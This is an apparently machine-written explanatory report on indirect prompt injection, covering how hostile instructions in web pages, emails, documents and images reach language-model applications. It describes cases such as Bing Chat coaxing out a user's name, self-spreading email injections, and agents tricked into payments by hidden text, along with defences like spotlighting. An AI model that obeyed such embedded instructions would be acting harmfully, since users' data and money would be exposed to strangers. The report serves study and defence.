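# Indirect Prompt Injection in Language-Model Applications: Entry Through Third-Party Content, Inherited Trust and Delayed Activation

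## What indirect prompt injection is

Indirect prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An outsider places instructions in content that the software will later read, such as an email, a web page or a shared document. The software fetches that content during normal use and passes it to the model, which may follow the instructions as though they came from the user or the developer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model treats that line as an order.

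OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, kept prompt injection first in its 2026 list for language-model applications, SC Media reported. According to the security vendor Invicti (2026), the entry now also covers instructions that persist in memory and the wider damage possible when models act on their own. The ranking reflects practitioners' concerns more than the frequency of attacks, because it still rests mainly on a community vote. That vote did not always agree with the incident data that OWASP analysed for the first time that year.

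### The parts of an application

A language model takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. All the text it works from must fit in its context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once. The developer usually starts the window with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions about the application's purpose and how it should behave. The user's request comes after that.

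Applications then add much of their own text to the window. In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents or the web and copies the passages it finds into the window. A tool is a function, such as one that opens a file or sends an email. The model can call it by writing a request in a set format, and the application runs the function and adds the result to the window. An agent is a model that chooses and calls tools, often many in a row, to carry out a task. Memory is text that an application stores after one conversation and puts back into the window in later ones. A reusable skill is a saved procedure, made of written instructions and sometimes code, that an agent can load for similar jobs. Conversation history, memory and skills make up the application's persistent state, meaning anything it carries from one request to the next.

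All of this material reaches the model through the same channel. As the software developer Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens".

Suppose an office assistant can read its user's email, search the firm's documents, remember facts between conversations and send messages. A stranger emails the user. Most of the email is a plausible enquiry about an order, but one passage asks the assistant to send a contract from the firm's files to an outside address. Without opening the email, the user asks the assistant to summarise the new mail. If the assistant sends the contract, the injection has worked, and the stranger needed only the user's email address to carry it out.

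The office assistant is vulnerable because it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". In OpenAI's terms, an attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the inbox is the source and the ability to send messages is the sink.

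### Who writes the text and who is harmed

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the hostile text. This usually harms the developer. In September 2022, for example, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used a language model to answer any post about remote work. The startup was embarrassed when people soon found that they could make the bot say whatever they liked, including a threat against the president.

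In indirect injection, the user and the developer are both honest, and a third party with no access to the application writes the malicious text. The harm falls on the user, or on the firm whose files the assistant can search. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines all prompt injection this way, as a third party misleading the model with malicious instructions, and compares it to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. This definition is narrower than the original, which also covers users who attack an application directly.

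Jailbreaking targets the model itself. A jailbreaker, normally the user, tries to get a model to produce what its safety training withholds, such as instructions for making a weapon. Willison's *Prompt injection*, a series of posts running since 2022, describes prompt injection as an attack on an application built on top of the model, which exploits the way the application joins trusted and untrusted text. The harm depends on what the application can do. A hijacked translation tool might start responding in pirate speak, whereas a hijacked email assistant can leak the user's email.

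This difference matters to anyone buying protection, because a filter trained on jailbreaks looks for forbidden subjects and the stranger's email contains none. A request to send a contract to a certain address is ordinary, and the assistant should follow it if it comes from the user. The request is a problem only because a stranger wrote it, which a filter that examines only the wording cannot reliably detect.

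*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies jailbreaking as a form of direct prompt injection. Willison calls this a misclassification. The two do overlap, since some jailbreaks override a system prompt and some injections use jailbreaking techniques. The disagreement has little bearing on indirect injection, though, which the institute covers under a separate heading.

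### How the attacker moved from the user's seat to the content

On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, were open to an equivalent of SQL injection, an old attack on databases. The post called this a prompt-injection attack, and Willison (2025) credits it with coining the term. It came into general use after 12 September 2022, when Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, applied it to examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate a text that contained a contrary instruction, and the model followed that instruction instead. It did so even when warned that the text might contain tricks.

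Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) published an early academic treatment, *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They built a framework for composing hostile prompts and tried it on GPT-3. They studied goal hijacking, which makes the model drop the developer's task for the attacker's, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal the developer's hidden instructions. Simple handcrafted inputs were enough, and they concluded that an attacker needed little skill. The attacker in their work was still a malicious user.

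In February 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker is the user. Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks in which someone else prompts the model. They argued that once an application retrieves outside content, anyone who can get text into that content can prompt the model without interacting with the application. They compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from an unknown source, and supported the argument with demonstrations on Bing Chat and other systems. They also foresaw that an injection might copy itself into an application's memory and so outlast the session in which it arrived. Unlike in Perez and Ribeiro's setting, the victim can be a user who never types anything hostile.

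### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. Hardy (1988) illustrates it with what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics on how people used the programming language, so the operators had given it permission to write files in the directory where it stored them. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

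A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with the debugging output on the user's behalf.

Hardy could not find a faulty line in the compiler. Its code was correct when written, and became wrong when the operators added the extra permission. The compiler drew some authority from its own licence and some from whoever ran it, and had no way to keep the two apart. Tymshare first added a command that let a program declare which authority it was using, but some applications soon turned out to need more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify a particular file and carry the permission to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then hand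 over a capability for that file, not just its name.

The office assistant is the same kind of deputy. It has the user's authority over the mailbox and the document store, and the stranger, who has none, tries to use that authority through the assistant. While the Tymshare user could only choose a file name in a job whose other steps the compiler's code had fixed, the stranger can propose an entirely new job, and the assistant may work out the steps.

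### Where the comparison with SQL injection fails

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an attack on applications that send commands to a database in the language SQL. A careless developer builds a command by joining fixed text to whatever a visitor typed into a form, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can get the database to run it. The standard defence is the parameterised query, in which the developer supplies the command with a placeholder and the visitor's text separately, and the database never interprets that text as a command.

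Willison at first hoped that the same fix would work, with an interface that had separate fields for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such fields and was still vulnerable through the data field. Separating them in the interface evidently did not keep instructions and data separate inside the model. In April 2023 Willison added that the idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

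In December 2025 the NCSC, the British government's cybersecurity agency, called the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. David C, its technical director for platforms research, had noticed that security professionals who knew web applications well tended to assume that prompt injection was the same kind of flaw. Engineers can enforce the boundary between commands and data in a database, but a language model only predicts the next token and has no such boundary. Training a model to favour some instructions over others, or marking outside text as data, tries to impose a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C therefore adapts Hardy's term and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy did with capabilities. David C argues that they can only make a language model's confusion less likely and less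 harmful, and that an organisation that cannot accept the remaining risk may have to do without the model.

This is an expert's judgement, not a proof, that it is "very possible" that attacks on current models may never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The claim concerns only the model. Ordinary code outside it can still block a contract from being sent to an unknown address, whatever the model outputs, and David C recommends safeguards of that kind over attempts to keep hostile text out. The comparison with SQL injection encourages developers to wait for a patch. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had pushed developers towards better defaults. By then they had a complete fix to adopt, which may never exist for prompt injection.

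### Entry, trust and timing

The stranger's email can do harm only if its hidden passage gets into the context window, a step this report calls entry. Entry is easy by email because anyone can write to the user and the assistant reads what arrives. Planting the same passage in the firm's own documents would take more work.

The effect of the stranger's request depends on how the application passes text between its components, the parts that hand data on. Suppose one component condenses the morning's mail into a short summary that includes the request to send the contract. The next component receives the summary as the application's own output. If it treats the summary as reliable without checking where the content came from, the request inherits the trust given to the application, even though nobody chose to trust the stranger. To prevent this, the summary would have to keep a record of the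 content's source, known as provenance.

The passage can take effect immediately or later. The injection is immediate if the assistant sends the contract while it is still preparing the summary. But the assistant might only save a note to memory that copies of contracts go to a certain address. Nine days later, the user asks it to send a contract to a client, and it sends a copy to the stranger as well. The user may have deleted the email by then. This is called delayed activation, because the text does no harm when the assistant reads it and takes effect during a later request. Delayed activation has a planting stage, when the application retains the text, and a trigger, the later event that activates it.

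### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves the stated goal. If the contract leaves the firm in 9 of 100 runs, the rate is 9%.

The figure depends heavily on what the experimenters count as a successful attack. Suppose that in those same 100 runs the assistant takes up the stranger's request in 40, tries to send something in 15 and sends the right document to the right address in 9. Three teams could report 40%, 15% and 9% for identical behaviour, depending on which of these outcomes they counted. Under the strictest count, an assistant that tries to obey but cannot find the contract also scores as safer than one that finds and sends it.

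The number of attempts matters as well. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a 1% success rate, a stranger who sends 100 emails has about a 63% chance of getting through. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better. This is why Willison (2025), in *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, says that 99% is a failing grade in application security.

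The strength of the attack can change the measured success rate most of all. Willison reports on *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against injection and jailbreaking with adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular defence they face. Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data, let through 28% of fixed attacks and 99% of automated adaptive ones. PIGuard, which filters text before it reaches the model, let through 0% and 71%. PIGuard is therefore not close to a complete defence, though a reader who saw only the 0% could reasonably think so. Rates can fairly rank two systems only when the model, the tools, the attacker's goal, the number of tries and the attacker's effort are the same for both.

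## How third-party text reaches the model

Third-party text passes through several pieces of ordinary software before a model reads it. After someone publishes or sends the text, a search or retrieval step selects it, a converter reduces it to plain text, and the application copies the result into the context window. An attack can fail at any of these steps. Each step also tends to discard evidence of where the text came from, so the context window may contain little to show that a third party wrote it.

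### From a web page to the context window

Suppose the office assistant can search the web, and its user asks it to find a supplier of printer parts. This time the stranger has published a page about printer parts and buried an instruction to AI assistants in it.

At this stage the stranger only has to write somewhere the assistant might look, such as on their own website or in a comment, review or job advert on somebody else's. The web address is an unreliable guide to authorship, because a newspaper article and the comments under it share one address. An application that records only the address will attribute a reader's comment to the newspaper.

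Getting the text selected is usually harder. An assistant that searches the web may open only the first few results, so the stranger has to push the page up the rankings or choose a subject that few other pages cover. In a firm's document store, retrieval software typically cuts documents into passages, turns each passage and the user's request into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the request's. The stranger has to guess roughly what users will ask and put the instruction in the same passage as the text that matches the question, because the software may leave out the rest of the document. Both kinds of ranking mainly measure relevance, so a high rank is no evidence that the author is honest. A passage separated from its document can also lose the heading that marked it as a customer's letter or a reader's comment.

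A web page arrives as HTML, code that describes what a browser should display and how. Applications often strip out the code and keep the words, since the code takes up space in the context window. The remaining words can include text that a person looking at the page would not notice, such as white text on a white background or text positioned beyond the edge of the screen. After conversion, this hidden text looks the same as the visible text. An attacker does have to hide the instruction somewhere the converter keeps. An instruction placed in an HTTP header, a line of technical information that a web server sends ahead of the page, never reaches an application that works only from the page's text, because headers are not part of the HTML.

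Finally, the application assembles the prompt. *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2025) writes this step as *P* = Combine(*T*, *C*, *f*(*I*)), where *T* is the developer's template, *C* is the outside content, *f*(*I*) is the instruction that the application derives from the user's request *I*, and *P* is the prompt the model receives. The formula has no term for who wrote *C*. A developer can add a label naming the source to the template, but the label is also text in the same sequence. The application may cut a long page short before it reaches an attacker's instruction. In tests by Yi and colleagues, instructions at the end of the outside content succeeded more often than those at the beginning or in the middle.

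### Email, documents, code, tools and images

Email largely skips the selection step, since the assistant reads all new mail. Greshake and colleagues call this active delivery. In passive delivery, the attacker waits for a search to find the text. Calendar invitations offer a similar route if strangers can send them, because an assistant may read the free-text description when the user asks about the day's meetings. *Notes from Underground* (July 2026), a study of criminal forums by the security company Proofpoint, predicts that attackers will start using invitations this way. Messages and invitations carry the sender's address, but a summary of them may omit it.

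Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, warns that an attacker may be able to influence the model in Google's office software without any direct input from the user.

An attacker who wants to put text in a shared document store needs either write permission or an employee who will upload the file. Firms routinely store contracts and CVs from outsiders, so the employee doesn't have to be careless. The store may then list the employee as the file's owner, and an application that uses this record to identify the source will attribute the outsider's text to the employee.

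Code repositories have the same weakness. A programmer who downloads a package also downloads its comments and documentation, and a coding assistant may read them alongside the programmer's own work. Tool results can mix a firm's own text with outside text in a single record. If the assistant opens a support ticket from the firm's database, the application can identify which tool returned the ticket but may have no indication that a customer typed half of it. Tool descriptions, extensions and stored memories can also bring in outside text.

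Images get past any filter that examines only text. A model that accepts images can read words in them, and some applications convert images to text first. Greshake and colleagues had some success steering LLaVA, a small, openly available model, through an image, but they left concealing the words for later work. They also point to an exploit in which a website adds hostile text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the result into ChatGPT.

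### The first demonstrations

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and on GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as a programmer typed. They also tried them on applications they built themselves on OpenAI models, with mock tools for searching, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They grouped the possible harms as information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability.

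In a test of Bing Chat, researchers put instructions in the HTML comments of a page, which a browser does not display, and opened the page beside the chatbot. In one session, the instructions were to learn the user's real name. The tester, posing as a journalist, asked about the weather. The chatbot answered, then asked about the user's work and whether the user wrote under a real name. Once it had the name, it urged the user to follow a link that would have passed the name on. The researchers had instructed it to be persuasive and avoid suspicion, but had not suggested any topics or techniques.

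Other instructions made Bing Chat avoid *The New York Times* as a source, or deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, yet it followed similar text from a page. Microsoft had apparently filtered the user's messages but not the text from pages.

The mock applications allowed more dangerous tests. An assistant with access to email read a hostile message and forwarded it to the user's contacts, so the injection could spread between inboxes. Another fetched new instructions from a server that stood in for the attacker's. The results with Copilot were weaker, since instructions in a package's comments could affect its suggestions in small examples but had much less effect inside larger programs. Copilot's rules for choosing which code to put in the context window were secret, so the attacker could not be sure that the instructions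 would be included.

These demonstrations showed that outside text can take control of an application once it is in the context window. They provide little evidence of how often such text would reach the window in practice. The Bing Chat pages were local files, and the mock tools returned material the experimenters had prepared, so no hostile page had to rank in real search results. The study also reports no success rates, although the attacks often worked as first written.

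In 2023, Yi and colleagues released the initial version of BIPIA, the first benchmark for indirect prompt injection. They inserted instructions for 250 attacker goals into emails, web pages, tables, code and news articles, then asked models to summarise the articles and answer questions about the rest. All 25 models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. The attacks succeeded 11.8% of the time on average and 31% of the time against GPT-4. On the text tasks, models that ranked higher for general ability tended to be easier to hijack, with a correlation of 0.66.

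Success rates also varied by task, with attacks on GPT-4 succeeding in 15% of the email tests and 39% of the summarisation tests. Yi and colleagues suggest that this is because their summarisation prompt ended with the outside text, whereas the email prompt ended with the user's question. The models are now several generations old, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. BIPIA also placed every hostile instruction directly in the prompt, so it could not show whether anyone was publishing such instructions for real applications to find.

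### Counting injections on the web

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for prompt injections in about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Their sample covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They collected phrases typical of prompt injection from earlier research and reports, added variations in wording, and searched every page and its HTTP headers for the resulting 3,963 phrases. They also queried Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue machines connected to the internet, for pages that Common Crawl might have missed.

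The searches produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. To remove these, the researchers grouped matches that had the same phrase, surrounding text and position on the page. They inspected 1,000 groups to identify the features of common false positives, and gave the same label to matches that shared those features. They opened representative pages in a browser for the harder cases and reviewed the rest individually. A match counted only if it worked as an instruction to an automated reader and was not a quotation or an explanation. Two reviewers divided the work and cross-checked 200 entries from each share.

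This left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages. About half were in HTTP headers, and the researchers accepted these without further inspection, which seems reasonable because people don't publish tutorials in headers. More than half of the matches from Common Crawl were false alarms, so counting phrases without checking them would overstate the number of instances.

The headline figures combine separate searches. Only 12,075 of the confirmed instances came from the 1.2 billion addresses. They were on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million and one host in 87,000. The others came from Censys and Shodan, where the researchers searched only for pages that matched their phrases, so those results cannot show how common injection is.

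Most instances were copies. When the researchers grouped prompts with nearly identical wording, 54 templates accounted for 95% of instances. The most frequent, with 3,504 instances, was an instruction to return random numbers. Another appeared about once on each of 1,018 hosts, half of all hosts in the combined data. That pattern looks more like a shared server configuration than a thousand separate decisions, though Khodayari and colleagues found no evidence of coordination.

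### Who writes them, and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 81% of the instances. People who supplied content to a platform, such as employers posting job adverts, placed another 18%. Comments and similar contributions from users, the route people usually picture, accounted for under 2%, though they were spread over 81 hosts.

Many operators were defending their content. In 4,093 instances, they tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text. In another 3,096, they tried to expose bots, for example by asking any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word in its answer. In recruitment, some candidates used injections to try to get screening software to favour them, while employers used them to catch applications written by AI.

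The largest category was disruption, with 8,894 instances, most of them meant to make a model produce garbage. Disruption prompts mainly targeted crawlers and scrapers, programs that collect web content in bulk. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but a site owner who feeds random numbers to a scraper may see it as self-defence. A prompt could belong to several categories, so the totals overlap.

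Attempts to promote a product, person or source accounted for 1,521 instances, over a third of which came from one website that called itself the authority on its subject. Only 13 instances, on 10 hosts, were attempts to extract secrets or system prompts, like the stranger's attempt to get a confidential contract from the office assistant.

About 70% of all instances were in places that browsers do not display, such as headers, comments and data meant for search engines. The researchers also judged most of the prompts in the displayed part of the page to be hidden, which brought the hidden share to around seven in eight. But their test for displayed text counted anything that had less contrast than accessibility guidelines recommend or was outside the visible area of the window, so it may have included some pale text and page footers that a reader could find with effort.

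Older copies in the Internet Archive suggest that many of these prompts had been online for some time. Of the affected pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time. Khodayari and colleagues started from pages that had one in October 2025 and looked backwards, so they could not count prompts that site owners had removed before then.

### Whether models obey what is out there

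Khodayari and colleagues tested whether these prompts work by asking 13 models to summarise 100 pages, each containing a different prompt. Each model received every page in four versions: plain text, the full HTML, the raw response including headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser renders it. The researchers read the answer from each of the 5,200 trials to see whether the model had followed the injected instruction.

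| Version of the page | Model followed the instruction | Run ended in an error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Rendered snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Full HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8%, based on 300 trials across three models. Larger models and closed ones, which companies offer only as a service, followed between 2.4% and 3.4% of the plain-text prompts.

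Khodayari and colleagues conclude that page structure helps a model recognise hidden text as suspicious, and that a model given plain text lacks that help. Errors complicate the comparison, because full HTML and raw responses were often too long for a model's context window, and a model that fails to produce a summary cannot follow an injection. But errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because excluding the failed runs would raise the HTML rate only from 1.1% to about 1.4%, and the snapshots had a low rate with few errors.

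Also, the four versions may not all have contained the instruction, because only the raw response includes headers and a snapshot of the rendered page may omit some hidden text. The trials therefore do not isolate how structure affects a model that has received the prompt. They do suggest that conversion, which many developers consider routine, changes the risk.

Closed models pointed out the injection in 25% of trials and small models in 5%. In six cases, a model identified the injected instruction and followed it anyway. None of the models had tools, so the trials measured effects on a summary and cannot show what an agent would have done next.

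The survey certainly missed some injections. A search for known English phrases misses other languages, encoded text, words in images and polite requests that never mention earlier instructions. Common Crawl also lacks most pages behind a login, and a malicious site can show its prompt only to AI agents. These gaps affect the study's description of the prompts as well as its count. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the prompts they found were attempts to replace the model's task outright, but many of the phrases they searched for were of that kind. An instruction phrased as ordinary product advice would probably not appear in the data.

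### Criminal use in 2026

Security companies have looked more specifically for malicious injections. Google scanned several editions of Common Crawl for known injection phrases, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. Its April 2026 report describes pranks, attempts to win recommendations, and notes asking AI tools to include useful context in their summaries. One site tried to lure AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a few attempts to steal data or delete a user's files, most of them crude and apparently experiments by individual site owners. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but the report gives no totals, so the increase could be from a very small number.

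Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published more worrying cases in March 2026. One, found in December 2025, was a page selling supposed military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. It contained 24 injection attempts, all intended to make AI ad reviewers approve the scam. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a working ad checker. Its other examples include a gambling site posing as a better-known brand, and pages with instructions for agents to make a donation or send $5,000 to a stranger's account.

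Unit 42 found that 38% of the injections in its data were in visible plain text, which seems to contradict the survey by Khodayari and colleagues. Much of the difference probably comes from what each team counted. Unit 42's categories cover page contents but not HTTP headers, and two of its visible examples were in page footers, which the survey's broader test might have classed as hidden.

An attacker can plan for every step between publishing a page and getting its text into the context window. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (July 2026) describes a payment scam run through a documentation site for a fake Python package. The scammers filled the page with search terms so that agents looking for help with the package would find it. In text positioned off the screen, they told the agent that it had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error. They repeated the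 offer in structured data meant for search engines, which Zscaler thinks some agents may trust more than ordinary page text. They had also set up ten code repositories linking to similar sites. One of those sites, which tried to make agents buy running shoes, is also among Unit 42's examples, so the two companies' cases partly overlap.

Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments with no spending limit, and ran it in a sandbox with 26 models. Four paid: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler did not report how often each model paid over repeated runs. The scammers' cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site asked for, so those payments may have come from earlier frauds.

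Zscaler's second case was a copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text labeling it the official site. When the agent also had the real site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided. An attacker who controls what the selection step returns can therefore remove the evidence that exposes the fake.

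Criminals are also starting to sell tools and services for indirect injection. Proofpoint found them advertised on closed forums and expects buyers to combine them with malicious advertising. An advertisement on a busy website would bring the attacker's text to agents that never searched for it.

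## Why models follow instructions in text they were given to read

An assistant should report the contents of third-party text without following any instructions in it, but nothing in the design of a standard language model ensures this. The model processes everything in its context window together, and whether it treats a sentence as an instruction to follow depends on patterns it learned in training.

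### One sequence of tokens

A model first uses a table to replace each token with a list of numbers, its embedding. The table has one entry per token, so "send" gets the same embedding in the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages. Depending on the vocabulary, between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the system prompts also appeared in the messages.

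The model then combines tokens through attention, which updates the numbers at each position using a weighted sum over the text so far. When the assistant writes its summary, that sum includes the system prompt, the user's request and the email. The model must give the email some weight to summarise it, so the request to send the contract enters the sum in the same way as the harmless enquiry about an order.

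Applications mark where each message begins and the role of its source, but these markers are tokens like the rest of the input. An outsider can put a copy of a marker in a web page, and unless the application removes it, the copy gets the same embedding as a real one. Even a genuine marker does not restrict how the text after it can affect the model, because the model has only learned that text after a given marker should usually be treated a certain way.

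Training also makes it harder for models to separate instructions from data. Developers reward chat models for doing what a prompt asks, and the request can be anywhere in the prompt. For example, a user may paste in an exam paper and type "do question 3", which requires the model to follow an instruction inside the pasted text. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, partly blame this training for models' failure to separate instructions from data.

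### A request and a report of a request

Suppose an email contains the sentence "Please send the signed contract to the address below." If the user asked for a summary, the assistant should report that the sender wants the contract. If the user wrote "give Maria whatever she needs" and the email is from Maria, the assistant should probably send it. The sentence is identical in both cases, so the right response depends on who wrote it and what the user has authorised.

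A model can't rely on quotation marks to distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. People often quote instructions that they want someone to follow, and a stranger can leave the quotation marks out. Quotation marks work in programming languages because a parser applies a fixed rule to them. A developer could invent a similar rule for emails, but the model would have to learn it from examples and could get it wrong.

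A model may follow instructions in text it was given to read even when there is no attacker. Zverev and colleagues describe a mock email client running on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium model. The model was told to summarise some emails and never act on requests in them. One email, about a team-building event, asked the recipient to confirm receipt, and the model called the function that sends email.

### Measuring separation

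To measure the problem, Zverev and colleagues treat a model as a function *g* with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They take a task *s*, some data *d* and a short test instruction *x* that has nothing to do with the task. They put *x* in the data for one run and in the instructions for another, then compare the outputs:

sep(*g*) = E[*D*(*g*(*s*, *x* + *d*), *g*(*s* + *x*, *d*))]

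*D* measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ, and E is the average over many combinations of task, data and test instruction. A model that joins its two inputs scores zero, because moving *x* between them changes nothing. The score should be high for a model that obeys instructions but only processes data, because it should behave differently in the two runs.

Nobody can calculate this score exactly for a real model, because it has too many possible outputs. The practical version uses test instructions with a telltale answer. For example, the model is asked to judge the sentiment of a statement about a failed product launch, and the test instruction, *x*, asks what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has almost certainly answered the question. The practical score is the share of cases in which the model does not give the telltale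 answer when *x* is in the data, counting only cases in which it does give that answer when *x* is in the instructions. A second score, utility, is how often the model answers when *x* is in the instructions, where it should.

The dataset, SEP, has 9,160 cases. The researchers tested nine models, using the system prompt for instructions and the user message for data. Separation ranged from 13% for Phi-3-mini to 73% for Gemma-2B, with GPT-4 at 21%. Gemma-2B's score is less impressive because its utility was only 37%. Larger or newer models in the same family tended to separate instructions from data less well, perhaps because they were better at doing two tasks at once.

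The researchers then tried three remedies. They picked the best of several prompt templates, searched automatically for extra tokens that improved separation, and fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on new examples. The averages for the seven openly available models were:

| Remedy | Separation | Utility |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best prompt template | 52.6% | 62.3% |
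| Automatically chosen tokens | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Fine-tuning nearly solved the problem on this test but greatly reduced utility, which fell from 83% to 17% for Llama-2, for example. GPT-4 did much better with a good prompt, reaching 95% separation and 97% utility. However, GPT-4 had helped generate the dataset, which may have given it an advantage, and it still followed hundreds of test instructions despite being prompted to treat them as data.

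The scores without a remedy are probably too low, since developers train models to obey user messages and the test put the data in those messages. A model that answers a question about crows also would not necessarily send a stranger a contract. Because the questions are harmless, safety training gives a model no reason to refuse them, so a high score is unlikely to come from a model that has merely learned to recognise dangerous requests.

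### What the model registers about the source

A model may resist an injection because it detects that the text came from a web page, or because the text resembles a familiar kind of attack. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined models' internal activity to distinguish between these explanations. They placed identical passages of web text inside markers for five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier, called a role probe, to identify the marker from the internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

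The researchers ran these probes on users' messages from 200 real conversations in each of four models, then marked the same messages as tool output. The probes still gave "user" an average probability between 76% and 88%, while the probability of "tool" stayed below 20%. If the models relied on the markers, the probes should have classified the messages as tool output, so the style of the text had more influence than its marker.

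They also tested whether this confusion predicts successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts, an agent summarised a web page containing an instruction to upload a private file. The instruction stayed the same, but the text around it varied, including any claim about its source. The researchers scored how strongly the instruction registered as the user's before the agent wrote anything. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest.

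The surrounding text might have affected obedience in other ways, so the experiment does not fully establish the cause. But the score predicted success even among attempts that claimed the same source, which makes the explanation more plausible. The four models had 20 billion to 120 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Ye and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

If Ye and colleagues are right, an office assistant can receive a stranger's email with a correct source marker and still process the request in it as though the user had made it. They conclude that models that resist injections today mostly do so by memorising attacks, which leaves them vulnerable to attacks that are worded differently. A model that has learned to distrust every request to upload a file may also refuse the user's own.

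### Marking untrusted text

One remedy is to make the source of the text more obvious throughout. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to do this. Delimiting puts symbols around the outside text, datamarking replaces every space in it with a special character, and encoding rewrites the whole text in a standard code that a capable model can read. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey the marked text.

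Hines and colleagues tested spotlighting on 1,000 synthetic documents with simple injected instructions to reply with a single keyword. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1% on a summarisation task, and encoding cut it to 0%. Datamarking did not reduce accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much less accurate, but GPT-4 still performed well. The researchers advise against using delimiters alone, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can add matching delimiters.

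Spotlighting changes the tokens that the model receives, but the model still has to apply the warning in the system prompt. It may also work for a different reason than its designers intended. Google tested a version on its Gemini models that inserted a marker every eight characters. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that this worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected instruction, which made the model less likely to recognise it as an instruction. Datamarking leaves words whole, so this explanation may not fully apply to it. Still, spotlighting can evidently lower the success rate of attacks without teaching a model anything about sources, which may help explain why it did badly against the adaptive attacks described earlier. Microsoft (2025), whose researchers invented spotlighting, lists it as one of several layers of defence.

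### Training models to rank their sources

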